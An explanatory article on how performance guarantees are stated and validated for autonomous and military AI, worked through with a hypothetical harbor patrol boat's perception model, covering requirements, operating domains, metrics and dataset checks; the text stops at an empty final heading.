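# Performance guarantees and validation for autonomous and military AI

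## What a performance guarantee is, and why learned systems upset ordinary validation

A performance guarantee is a claim that a system has a stated property, over stated conditions, with a stated probability and confidence, given stated assumptions. Builders of aircraft, ships, vehicles and weapons have long made such claims, and regulators and armed forces weigh them when deciding whether a machine may enter service. The methods used to support these claims were developed for machines whose designers could explain every part. Many newer machines contain software that nobody wrote line by line, because a computer derived it from examples. Some established methods do not work on such software, and others work only partly.

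Autonomy and AI are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, which then operates without external control. AI is one way to carry out the task, and machine learning is the branch of AI in which software learns from data. A warehouse cart that follows hand-written rules can be autonomous without machine learning. A model that draws boxes around ships on a lookout's screen is AI but isn't autonomous, because the lookout still does the job.

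A hypothetical uncrewed patrol boat watches the approach to a harbor. Its cameras feed a perception model, a trained model that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings. The basic requirement is that this model miss at most 3% of small craft within a set range. The patrol task delegated to the boat is the autonomy, the perception model is AI, and the route planner might be ordinary code. Testers would judge the model mainly by measures of performance, such as its miss rate, and the boat by measures of effectiveness, such as whether intruders reach the harbor unchallenged. The two kinds of measure can give different results, because a craft missed in one camera frame and reported in the next may have no effect on the mission.

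### The five components of a guarantee

The boat's full guarantee might be that the perception model detects at least 97% of the small craft that come within the set range, by day and night, in waves up to a stated height. It would include the testers' 95% confidence in this claim and their assumption that the craft in their trials resemble, in type and proportion, those the boat will meet.

Without the property (that the model reports a craft within the range), "97% reliable" doesn't specify what the model does reliably. The definition of a report also matters a good deal, because a loose scoring rule would count a skiff as detected even if the model first reported it in the last frame before a collision.

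If a guarantee leaves out the conditions, the maker can honestly quote a 97% detection rate from a calm week in June, and a buyer will assume it also holds on January nights. If the guarantee leaves out the probability, the remaining claim is only that "the model detects small craft". A single miss disproves that claim if it means the model detects every craft, but no trial could refute it under a looser reading.

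The probability describes the boat's performance and is easily confused with the confidence, which describes the strength of the evidence for that performance. Suppose 100 craft approach during a trial and the model misses three. The observed miss rate of 3% exactly meets the requirement, but a model with a true miss rate of 5% would miss three or fewer in about 26% of such trials. A claim at 95% confidence needs a test that an inadequate model would pass at most 5% of the time, so this trial falls well short.

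The arithmetic also assumes that the 100 craft are independent draws from the traffic the boat will face in service. If the testers hired ten motorboats and had each make ten passes, the trial would provide much less information than 100 independent draws, and the confidence figure would be wrong even if the testers calculated it correctly.

### Verification, validation, accreditation and the V-model

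*Product Validation*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, distinguishes verification, which proves that "the product was done right", from validation, which proves that "the right product was done". Verification supplies objective evidence that the product meets every "shall" statement in its specification. Validation tests the product in its intended environment, with its future operators if possible, to see whether it does what they need.

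A product can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the boat's specification defines small craft as motorboats and sailing dinghies, and the boat passes every test written from it. If the harbor turns out to be full of low wooden canoes, it is still the wrong boat for that harbor. IEEE's reference page *System Verification And Validation* attributes such failures to the translation of needs into requirements, which engineers never do perfectly. NASA advises writing a solid concept of operations early, describing how people will use the system, and consulting users repeatedly while the design is still cheap to change.

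Accreditation is a decision by an authority, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines as official certification that a model or simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. A harbor simulator that the navy has accredited for training crews is not thereby accredited as a source of evidence about miss rates. Defense officials wrote the policy with simulations in mind, but the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also applies it to trained models and their data. When the guidebook came out in February 2025, the military services had published no procedures for accrediting a machine-learning model.

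Systems engineers arrange this work in a diagram called the V-model. The left arm runs down from users' needs to system requirements, subsystem requirements, and the detailed design of each component. At the bottom, people build the components. The right arm runs up through tests, each matched to the level opposite. For the patrol boat, the need that "no small craft enters unobserved" leads to a system requirement about challenging intruders in time. That requirement leads to the 3% limit on the perception model, and the limit leads to designs for individual pieces of software. On the way up, engineers test each piece against its design, the perception subsystem against the 3% limit, and the boat against the system requirement. Validation is at the top right, where users compare the working boat with their original need.

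The scheme depends on two conditions that engineers seldom had to state. First, each item at the bottom must trace to something above it. Second, because tests cover only discrete points, engineers must be able to infer how the system behaves between them. If a hull handles well at 10 knots and at 14, they can usually trust it at 12.

### Failure rates and assurance levels

Civil aviation has the most developed system for matching the evidence required to the danger involved. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, classifies failures by their consequences. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class. Industry standards for aircraft systems and software add a development assurance level, from A to E, that sets how rigorous the development work must be.

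| Worst consequence of the failure | Class | Ceiling per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Catastrophic | about 1 in a billion | A |
| Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Hazardous | about 1 in 10 million | B |
| Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Major | about 1 in 100,000 | C |
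| Slight loss of safety margin or extra workload | Minor | about 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Inconvenience only | No safety effect | none | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s and the British requirements that followed. British regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. That gave a target of one per 10 million flight hours for all such faults combined. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

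A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts instead of demonstrating it in flight. If two independent channels each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10 billion. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable, and it does not accept meeting the number as enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

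The calculation suits parts that break at random, but a mistake in a requirement or program is present from the start and takes effect whenever the right circumstances arise. Engineers can find such mistakes in simple equipment by testing it exhaustively. For complex, integrated systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because engineers cannot determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Engineers rely on development assurance for these systems, which is planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. More severe possible failures require more of this work. Level A software therefore comes with a record of very careful development rather than a measured failure rate of one in a billion.

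The patrol boat's requirement is far looser. If the boat met one small craft an hour, a 3% miss rate would mean 0.03 misses per hour, about 30 million times the ceiling for a catastrophic failure. The comparison is rough because most misses would be harmless. Still, if a miss could lead directly to deaths, the safety argument could not rest on the perception model alone.

### How a model learns and how developers score it

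A perception model starts as a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of them. In supervised learning, the usual approach for perception, developers supply images that people have labeled, here "small craft" or "no small craft". For each batch of images, software compares the model's outputs with the labels, computes a penalty for the errors, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty. The process repeats until the model stops improving.

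A model can do well on these images by learning their quirks, so developers keep some images back. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook gives 10 to 30% as the typical share for the test set, which is not used for learning. With 10,000 images, developers might reserve 2,000. They use the other 8,000 for training and validation, often through cross-validation. For example, they might split the 8,000 into five groups of 1,600, train on four, score the model on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been used for scoring. Developers use the validation scores to make choices such as the size of the network. Once those choices are final, they usually train once more on all 8,000 images and only then score the model on the test set.

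Developers use the "validation set" to tune a model. This has little to do with validation in the engineering sense, because it does not show whether the model suits its mission. The test set can also lose its value if developers adjust the model in response to its test score and test it again, because the test images then influence the model too. This is a good reason to set aside further test sets for outside testers, a practice the guidebook describes.

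Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 test images contain a small craft. The model reports 97 of them and misses three. It also raises a false alarm on 60 of the 1,900 empty images. Two standard measures describe the result:

- Recall is the share of real craft that the model reports: 97 out of 100, or 97%. The boat's 3% limit on misses is a demand for recall of at least 97%.
- Precision is the share of reports that are correct: 97 out of 157, or about 62%.

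Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is almost 97% here, but a model that never reported anything would score 95%, because 95% of the images are empty. A requirement for recall alone is just as easy to meet, since a model that raised an alarm on every image would have perfect recall and a precision of 5%. Developers can usually trade recall against precision by moving the threshold at which the model raises an alarm. The boat's basic requirement puts no limit on false alarms.

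### What breaks

In ordinary software, a reviewer can start from a requirement ("the boat shall sound its horn when a craft closes within 200 meters"), find the lines of code that implement it, and trace those lines back to the requirement. A line with no requirement behind it is suspect. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a briefing by two standards bodies on their draft guidelines for machine learning in aviation, contrasts this with a learned design, which people cannot directly understand or trace to functional needs. In the boat's network, many of the parameters that help recognize a canoe also help dismiss a gull, and none of them has a requirement of its own.

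As a result, the checks at the bottom of the V-model lose most of their value. An inspector can still confirm that the software multiplies its numbers correctly, but this does not show that it will behave as required. Engineers can still test against the 3% limit and run trials of the whole boat, but they lose the chain of smaller checks beneath those tests, on which development assurance relies heavily. The August 2025 draft therefore went no higher than level C.

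Inferring a system's behavior between tested conditions also fails. Small changes in the input can produce sharply different outputs, a weakness that testers call brittleness. The Department of Defense notes that physical systems also have abrupt transitions, but engineers know about them. For example, an aircraft's behavior changes quickly near the speed of sound, and two-way voice links become much harder to use as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where the equivalent points lie. Unacceptable results can be scattered throughout the range of conditions, well away from its edges. Standard experimental designs assume smooth behavior between the tested points, so they tend to make a learned system look more predictable than it is. Repeating a test may not help much, because testers cannot reproduce the same waves and glare down to the pixel.

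Rule-based AI does not raise these problems in the same way. The same guidebook treats it, for testing purposes, as "just software".

The third difficulty is that part of the specification is never written down. Koopman and Wagner observe in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that when a vehicle's autonomy comes from machine learning, its requirements and high-level design are implicit in the training data. The patrol boat's written requirement refers to "small craft", but which objects the model treats as small craft depends on thousands of decisions by the people who collected and labeled the images. If they left kayaks unlabeled, thinking them irrelevant, the model would learn to ignore kayaks. The test set, drawn from the same collection and labeled by the same people, would count each missed kayak as a correct answer, so the model could still meet its 97% requirement.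 Conventional systems can also pass verification and fail validation, but here the faulty requirement appears in no document that a reviewer could read.

Training data serve as part of a learned system's specification, so they need checks of their own. According to the National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, training data should be both sound, meaning that each sample is a legitimate input, and complete, meaning that the samples cover all the inputs the system might receive. Completeness is much harder to achieve, because rare events are difficult to record and data on events that have not happened yet can only come from simulation. If the boat's images include no fog, a high average score does not support a guarantee whose conditions include fog.

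## Turning a mission into requirements that can be tested

The navy that orders the patrol boat wants the harbor watched, but the developers of the boat's perception model need a measurable target, such as a 3% miss rate. Engineers derive that target from the mission by deciding where the boat will work, which tasks it must do there, and how well each part must perform for those tasks to succeed.

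The Department of Defense recommends deriving the requirements for autonomy from those of the mission early in a program, with testers taking part. Its guidebook on autonomous systems lists what the autonomy requirements must specify: the decisions the machine must make, the knowledge it needs to make them, the criteria for judging them, and the conditions under which it must make them. The patrol boat, for example, must decide whether to challenge an approaching craft, and for that it needs to know the craft's position, course and type. Its decisions are good if it stops intruders in time and leaves the harbor's ferries alone.

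Engineers can storyboard such tasks and review the storyboards with future operators. This reveals assumptions that a human crew would make without thinking. For example, a coxswain knows not to challenge the harbormaster's launch, but the designers of an autonomous boat need that rule in writing.

### Writing down the operating domain

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system has to work. Road engineers usually call it the operational design domain. Aviation has long used something similar. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) gives the example of the flight envelope, which includes the combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) at which an aircraft type must operate properly. For automated road vehicles, ISO's international standard *Road Vehicles — Test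 scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) arranges the conditions in a hierarchy and separates static attributes, such as road geometry and signs, from dynamic ones, such as weather, lighting and other traffic.

To turn a description like this into tests, engineers list the factors that could affect performance and divide each into levels. The patrol boat might have eight:

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
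|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Day | Twilight | Night |
| Sea | Calm | Moderate | Rough |
| Visibility | Clear | Rain | Fog |
| Sun glare | None | Partial | Strong |
| Type of craft | Motorboat | Sailing dinghy | Canoe |
| Speed of craft | Drifting | Slow | Fast |
| Background | Open water | Shoreline | Docks |
| Other traffic | None | A few vessels | Crowded |

One level from each row makes one condition, such as a canoe drifting past the docks on a calm, clear night. Eight rows with three levels each give 3⁸, or 6,561, conditions. If each condition were tested once for half an hour, the trials would take about 137 days of round-the-clock testing, plus any time spent waiting for the right weather, such as fog with rough seas.

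Some combinations are impossible. The sun can't dazzle a camera, so two of the three glare levels don't apply at night, which leaves 5,103 conditions. But each new three-level factor triples the total. With 20 factors there are about 3.5 billion conditions, and with 26 about 2.5 trillion. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook gives the same range, billions to trillions, for the conditions and scenarios that an autonomous system may meet. It lists many weather factors, including humidity, currents and sun angle, as well as terrain, background clutter, adversaries and friendly forces. Testers can try only a small fraction of these conditions, so they need a method for choosing which ones to test.

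A list of conditions leaves out how often each one occurs, and a system's overall error rate depends on that. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its maker has promised a German customer 90% accuracy. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%. A second tester who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86% and would reject the product. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, and with that mix the accuracy is 90.7%.

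Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expresses the same dependence as a formula. Let Pr(x) be the probability of meeting the input x in service, and let e(x) be 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Then, summing over all possible inputs:

P(failure) = Σ e(x) · Pr(x)

A model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so e(x) is fixed and chance enters only through which inputs occur. The same boat with the same software can therefore meet its 3% limit in one harbor and exceed it in another. If the model misses 2% of craft by day and 8% at night, its overall miss rate is 2.6% where 10% of the traffic comes at night and 3.8% where 30% does.

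A large domain has too many combinations for anyone to write down a separate probability for each. Wiesbrock asks modelers only for the share of each level within each factor and a description of how the factors depend on one another, as temperature depends on season. The shares are far easier to find out than the probabilities of the combinations, which an algorithm then calculates. The worked example is an automatic train that must detect obstacles on the track.

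The method is more reliable when the surroundings don't react to the system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) contrasts driving, where engineers can specify the weather, road classes and speeds fairly well in advance, with military command and control, which takes place in a contested space that is hard to describe this way. If smugglers learn that the patrol boat is poor at detecting them at night, they will come at night, and last year's traffic figures will be useless. When an opponent can choose the conditions, a separate limit for each important condition is safer than a limit on the average.

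### Land, sea, air and space

A truck, a drone or a lunar lander would need a different list of factors. The environment also affects how testers can gather evidence, including ground truth, the record of what was really there, which they use to score the system.

| | What varies | Repeating a trial | Ground truth | Safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Road layout, markings, surfaces, pedestrians, weather | Easy on a closed track, hard in live traffic | Surveyed tracks; satellite positioning on test vehicles and dummies | Usually: brake or pull over |
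| Sea | Waves, spray, glare, currents, craft of all sizes | Testers can repeat a course but not the waves | Position loggers on hired craft; many other small craft carry no transponder | Often: stop and drift, given enough room |
| Air | Wind, ice, cloud, altitude, other aircraft | Testers can refly a route, at a high cost per flight and in different weather | Radar tracking; satellite and inertial positioning | None for an airplane; a multirotor drone can hover until its battery runs low |
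| Space | Harsh light and deep shadow, radiation, temperature, signal delay | Rarely possible in space; mostly simulators and ground rigs | Telemetry and tracking from Earth | Safe mode in a stable orbit; none during a landing |

The last column strongly affects the requirements. A delivery robot that gets lost on a sidewalk can stop, so its designers can focus much of their effort on making sure it recognizes when it is lost. An airplane has to keep flying until it lands, so its designers must require that enough functions still work after any likely failure to land it. A spacecraft in a stable orbit can usually turn its solar panels toward the sun and wait for instructions, but a lander halfway through its descent has no time to wait.

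Whether a stop is safe also depends on where it happens. The patrol boat can drift harmlessly in open water but would obstruct other vessels in a shipping channel, so the requirement should specify where it may stop. Each environment also has its own regulators, with different rules on what is acceptable.

### From a task to a limit on the model

Each task needs a measurable limit within the operating domain. Testers judge the boat by its mission performance and the model by its miss rate, so engineers need a calculation that links miss rate to mission performance.

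For the patrol boat, engineers could start with the range. A craft at 30 knots covers about 15.4 meters a second. If the boat needs 10 seconds to confirm a contact and another 30 to turn and hail it, the model must report the craft at least 620 meters before it reaches the harbor line. Engineers could then derive the allowed miss rate from the share of intruders the navy will accept getting in unchallenged. If that share is 5%, they might allot three percentage points to perception and two to everything else that can go wrong, such as a jammed rudder or a badly chosen route.

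Pai works through a more detailed example, a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a No Entry sign. Pilots watch for these signs anyway, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Engineers divide this allowance using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the faults that could cause it. They allot 4 in 10,000 per flight to signs missed by the learned component. Pai then halves the figure to 2 in 10,000, assuming an average of two signs on a four-hour flight.

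That figure limits missed signs, but developers score the network one image at a time. The number of images available depends on the aircraft. It taxis at up to 30 knots, and the system has to detect a sign from at most 85 meters away. The aircraft travels 46 meters in the 3 seconds the pilot takes to react, then another 20 while braking at 6 meters per second squared. This leaves about 19 meters, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The network processes 12 images in that time, and other software confirms the sign if enough of them show it.

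The acceptable miss rate per image depends heavily on how many images must show a detection before the network confirms a sign. If one image were enough, and misses in successive images were independent, the network could miss the sign in 49% of images and still overlook only 2 signs in 10,000. If confirmation took six images, under the same assumption, it could miss the sign in about 12%. However, if one image were enough, a single false detection would set off the alert.

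These figures assume that misses in different images are independent, which is doubtful here. Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds share the same glare and the same dirt on the lens, so a network that misses the sign in one will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network detects the sign in all twelve images or misses it in all twelve, the limit per image falls to 0.02%. The patrol boat's engineers likewise can't convert a 3% limit per craft into a limit per image until they know how the misses cluster.

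### Choosing what to measure

Even a well-derived limit can lead to a bad system if developers pursue nothing else. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook describes a hypothetical detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only a high probability of detecting an attack, the training process penalizes missed attacks heavily, and the model learns to raise the alarm on slight evidence. False alarms increase, possibly until the device is unusable on real missions.

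The patrol boat's requirement could lead to the same result. The model that found 97 of 100 craft also raised false alarms on 60 of 1,900 empty images. At one image a second, this would be about 114 false alarms an hour, and the crew on shore would soon stop looking. The requirement needs a second limit, perhaps one false alarm per hour, counted after the software has compared several images.

Developers often combine the two kinds of error in a single score. A common one is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

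F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With 97 craft found and 60 false alarms, the boat's F1 is about 0.75. Raising the alarm threshold might increase F1 to 0.90, with 90 craft found and 10 false alarms, but the boat would then miss 10% of craft and fail the requirement.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but commanders seldom would. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) makes a similar point about self-driving cars, where a needless stop is probably less serious than hitting a pedestrian. Once people decide how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, they can compare the boat's two settings directly. The lower threshold avoids seven misses but adds 50 false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm.

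A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of real craft detected against the share of empty images that raise an alarm, across the whole range of possible operating points. Many such curves have a knee, beyond which each extra detection brings many more false alarms. The Department of Defense cautions that the knee may not be the most effective operating point for the mission, even though it looks like the best compromise. The department suggests that developers train several models with different penalties, purely to map the curve. Commanders can then help choose the operating point, since developers can't determine by themselves which errors are acceptable for a mission.

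Averages cause similar problems when a model predicts a number. Suppose one model's estimate of the distance to a craft is always wrong by 10 meters, while another's is wrong by 1 meter in 99 cases out of 100 and by 80 meters in the remaining case. The second model has the lower average error and the lower mean squared error (65 against 100), but its one bad estimate is the most likely to cause a collision. Some training methods accept a larger average error to avoid extreme errors and may suit such a task better.

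### Requirements that are too broad, too narrow or untestable

The Department of Defense uses the example of a robot arm that has to grasp a tool without touching anything else to show how requirements go wrong. Systems engineers who lack expertise in autonomy may write that the arm shall not contact objects, which contradicts the requirement that it grasp the tool. If they replace the first rule with a list of objects to avoid, the arm may hit anything missing from the list. They may instead remove every statement about behavior as untestable, which leaves the designer with little more than a general aim.

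For an autonomous patrol boat, the requirement "The boat shall avoid other vessels" is too broad to test. "The boat shall turn 30 degrees to starboard when a vessel comes within 200 meters" is easy to test but too narrow, because the turn could run the boat onto rocks. A better version might require the boat to stay at least 50 meters from other vessels in 99% of encounters, with up to five vessels nearby and in stated sea conditions. Even this needs an exception, because the boat may have to approach an intruder to challenge it.

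Requirements that compare a system with people are hard to test, even though they look concrete. If the boat must detect craft "as well as a human lookout", testers need to know whether the lookout is the best or an average one, whether the lookout is fresh or at the end of a night watch, and whether to compare typical performance or the worst lapses. Other requirements are testable in principle but would take more trials than any program could afford. The AI guidebook therefore asks testers to check that a feasible test program exists before anyone sets the requirement.

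The department generally advises specifying what the system must achieve, and specifying how only when the method itself matters. Unnecessary detail often comes from human practice. For example, a lookout scans the horizon sector by sector because a person can face only one way at a time, but a boat with cameras on every side does not need to scan this way.

### Missions that change after design

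Armed forces often use equipment in ways its designers did not plan. The GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was designed for static targets such as buildings, but operators who needed to hit moving vehicles worked out techniques for doing so. The Department of Defense expects similar pressure to put autonomous systems to new uses. A surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS, designed for a low-intensity conflict, might have to fly where an enemy denies it GPS. A ground vehicle designed for well-marked American roads might be sent to Britain, where people drive on the left. Because no operator is continuously in control to adapt the technique, testers will probably have to show that the new use works.

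How much engineers must redo depends on what has changed. If the new mission only alters the mix of conditions, they can reweight existing results, an approach that Wiesbrock also describes. For example, moving the patrol boat from the first harbor to the one with more night traffic raises its expected miss rate from 2.6% to 3.8%. Engineers can calculate this without a new trial, as long as the two harbors are otherwise alike by day and by night. Reweighting doesn't work for untested conditions. If the boat moves to a port with drifting ice, the old guarantee doesn't apply until testers gather evidence there.

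### Certifying one task at a time

In task-based certification, an authority approves a system for individual tasks instead of for everything at once, much as a human trainee earns one qualification after another. In the process the Department of Defense describes, evaluators break the mission into tasks and subtasks, build realistic scenarios for each, and choose measures such as accuracy, completion time and safety. They then judge whether the system can do the task in its intended environment, instead of only checking requirements one by one. The system can enter service for limited work and take on more as it matures, while the authority withholds approval for tasks that lack enough evidence.

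The patrol boat's first certificate might cover only reporting craft by day, in calm or moderate seas and in clear weather or rain, with a person deciding on every challenge. These restrictions cut the 6,561 conditions to 972. The authority could add night work next, and later might let the boat hail craft by itself.

The approach has drawbacks. Realistic scenarios require time, specialists, simulators and test sites, and evaluators must use some subjective judgment when a task involves complex decisions. The approach also assumes that the system will keep gaining abilities, which some programs don't need. Tasks can also interfere with one another. A boat certified separately for tracking intruders and for keeping clear of ferries might lose an intruder while avoiding a ferry, so evaluators need to test each new task together with those they have already approved.

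## How a dataset is validated

Testers need labeled images to check whether the patrol boat stays within its 3% limit on missed craft. The test covers only the conditions that appear in those images, and the labels determine what counts as a miss.

### Data requirements

Engineers derive data requirements from the operating domain. These state which situations the dataset must include, how many examples of each, and how accurate the labels must be. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, counts the completeness and representativeness of datasets among the main challenges in approving machine learning. It commissioned a two-year research project on the subject, which ended with the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024). The consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, France's national testing laboratory and the software company Numalis.

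EASA defines a dataset as complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operating domain, and as representative if its key characteristics have about the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive. The two aims conflict when something important is rare. If one craft in 50 is a canoe, a representative test set of 1,000 craft holds 20 canoes, and a single missed canoe produces a 5% miss rate for canoes. Engineers could collect 300 canoes to measure that rate properly, but then canoes would be overrepresented and the overall average would need reweighting. The consortium considers this trade-off unavoidable and wants developers to document how they made it.

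The requirements should also specify what to record with each image, such as the light, the sea state and the type of craft. Nobody can check whether a dataset covers night and rough seas without a record of which images show them. The consortium had too little of this information about photographs of damaged aircraft for one of its coverage checks.

### Collection

The way data is collected can give a model a shortcut. A well-known example is MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles that the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA collected in the 1990s. In the usual benchmark, a model trains on 2,747 images of ten vehicle types taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees, then classifies 2,425 images taken at 15 degrees. Neural networks get more than 99% right. However, each vehicle type has much the same background in the training and test images, so a network can identify a vehicle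 partly from the ground around it. *Discovering and Explaining the Noncausality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li et al., 2023) measured how much each part of the image contributed to the networks' answers and found that the background contributed too. The high score is therefore weak evidence that a network would recognize the same vehicles parked somewhere else.

The patrol boat's developers would make the same mistake if they filmed all their canoes off one beach. They can guard against it by filming every type of craft against every background. They can also edit the craft out of some images and run the model again, because a model that still reports a canoe is relying on the beach.

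Data also age. A draft international standard that the consortium reviewed measures this as the share of records within a required age range. Experts have to set the range, because a picture of a canoe stays useful for decades, while a picture of the harbor is out of date once a new ferry terminal opens. An adversary may also tamper with the data, which is called data poisoning. For example, they could add images of a particular hull labeled "no craft" so that the model learns to ignore it. To check for these problems, the navy needs access to the data, and the Department of Defense advises securing that access in the contract.

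### Labeling

Two people can agree on most images and still disagree about most of the difficult ones. Suppose two labelers go through the same 1,000 harbor images and each marks 50 as containing a small craft. They agree on 960 images, but 930 of those are images that both left empty. Both saw a craft in only 30, and each marked another 20 that the other did not. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

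κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each marked 5% of the images at random would agree on 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, of them. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa measures the same thing for more than two labelers. According to the MLEAP Consortium, low agreement can come from a careless labeler or a difficult class, and if it is low everywhere, the task may be poorly defined. For example, the boat's labelers may not know whether a paddleboard counts as a small craft.

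Label errors limit what a test can measure. Suppose the test set has 20,000 images, of which labelers marked 1,000 as containing a small craft, and the model fails to report 30 of the 1,000. The measured miss rate is 3%. Two very different models could have produced it:

- In the first case, the 30 "craft" are really buoys that the labelers got wrong. The model found all 970 real craft and correctly ignored the buoys, so its true miss rate is zero.
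- In the second case, all 1,000 labels are right, but the labelers overlooked 30 more craft among the "empty" images. The model learned from the same people's work and overlooks them too. It has missed 60 of 1,030 craft, or 5.8%.

Because about 3% of the labels for craft are in doubt, the test can't distinguish a perfect model from one whose miss rate is almost twice the 3% limit. Adding more images with the same rate of labeling errors would not help. If the errors affected only 0.3% of craft, the measured miss rate would be off by roughly 0.3 percentage points at most, which is tolerable for this limit.

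Testers commonly recheck the images the model apparently got wrong. This finds the buoys but not the overlooked craft, so it can only improve the score. Checking a random sample of the empty images is fairer but inefficient, because 1,000 of the 19,000 would probably include only one or two of the 30 overlooked craft. A separate record, such as data from position loggers on hired boats, is better.

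The Singapore Maritime Dataset, a widely used set of harbor and ship videos, contained wrong class labels and badly placed bounding boxes. Kim and colleagues corrected them in *Object Detection and Classification Based on YOLO-V5 with Improved Maritime Dataset* (2022) and released the result as SMD-Plus. Scores on the original and corrected labels are not comparable, even for the same model and videos.

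Software such as Cleanlab can help find wrong labels by flagging images where a trained model's confident prediction differs from the label. The consortium tried it on the aircraft photographs, with a model trained to find dents and lightning strikes. Cleanlab flagged three images, but their labels were right and the model had missed the damage. This wasn't a fair test, because all three images came from the model's training data. The method needs predictions for images the model wasn't trained on, so developers have to plan for it before training, for example by using cross-validation.

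### Cleaning and preparing the data

Next, developers remove corrupt files, fix labels they know are wrong, and hide personal details such as faces. They convert measurements to consistent units and scales. They may also fill in missing values or add altered copies of existing images (augmentation).

Cleaning can remove cases that the system must handle. In the aircraft photographs, Cleanlab marked 284 of the 3,659 training images of dents (about 8%) as blurry. Deleting them is reasonable if inspectors will always take sharp pictures. But the patrol boat will often have spray on its lens, so deleting blurry images from its dataset would remove part of the operating domain. Anyone who checked the remaining images later would find nothing wrong with them, so developers need to record what they removed and why.

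### Partitioning and leakage

The standard division into training, validation and test sets assumes that the test images are new to the model. Video can easily break this assumption, a problem engineers call leakage. If a dinghy takes two minutes to cross the camera's view and the camera saves one image a second, the result is 120 nearly identical images. A random split that reserves 20% for testing puts about 96 of them in training and 24 in the test set. The model can recognize the 24 because it has already learned from that dinghy in that light, so its score doesn't show whether it would detect a different dinghy.

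To keep near-identical frames from appearing in both the training and test sets, developers put all the frames from an encounter in the same set. Keeping whole days or harbors together is stricter, because two encounters on the same afternoon share the same sun and waves. The Singapore Maritime Dataset has thousands of frames but only 81 videos, so it has far fewer independent examples than its frame count suggests.

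The Department of Defense asks testers to verify that the sets are statistically similar and that each is large and varied enough. These checks are sensible, but they don't detect leakage. A random split of video frames will pass them because neighboring frames, which are almost identical, end up in different sets. Testers also need to search for near-duplicates across the sets.

In the consortium's data, Cleanlab found 143 near-duplicates (3.9%) among the training images of dents and five among the 522 test images. The small size of the lightning-strike data was a worse problem. There were 28 images for training, six for validation and three for testing, and two of the 28 were near-duplicates. The project's target was 95% accuracy, but a test on three images, each scored right or wrong, can only give 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

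Augmentation can also cause leakage. The consortium made 20 altered copies of each lightning strike and five of each dent. If developers make such copies before splitting the data, a brightened or rotated version of a test image can end up in training. They should split first and augment only the training set.

None of this removes errors that run through the whole collection, such as the unlabeled kayaks. To catch those, the navy's testers could film their own craft in other months, using their own labelers and written rules on what to label. The department recommends that testers at least take part in partitioning the data, and it expects them to insist on being the accreditation authority for the independent test data.

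### Data cards

A data card is a short record that accompanies a dataset. The department recommends that it give the source of the data and a contact, the purpose and date of collection, a description of the items and labels with examples, every transformation and augmentation, and any known limitations or risks. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI, adds who collected the data and who labeled them.

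The patrol boat's card might state that the images were filmed from a harbor launch between April and October, that labelers began marking kayaks only in June, and that the developers deleted 600 blurred frames. A tester can then see, without opening an image, that the set has no winter images, that its early labels treat kayaks as background, and that the deletions may have removed images with spray. Without the card, the tester might take weeks to find these problems, or find them only when the boat failed in service.

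### What the Pentagon checks

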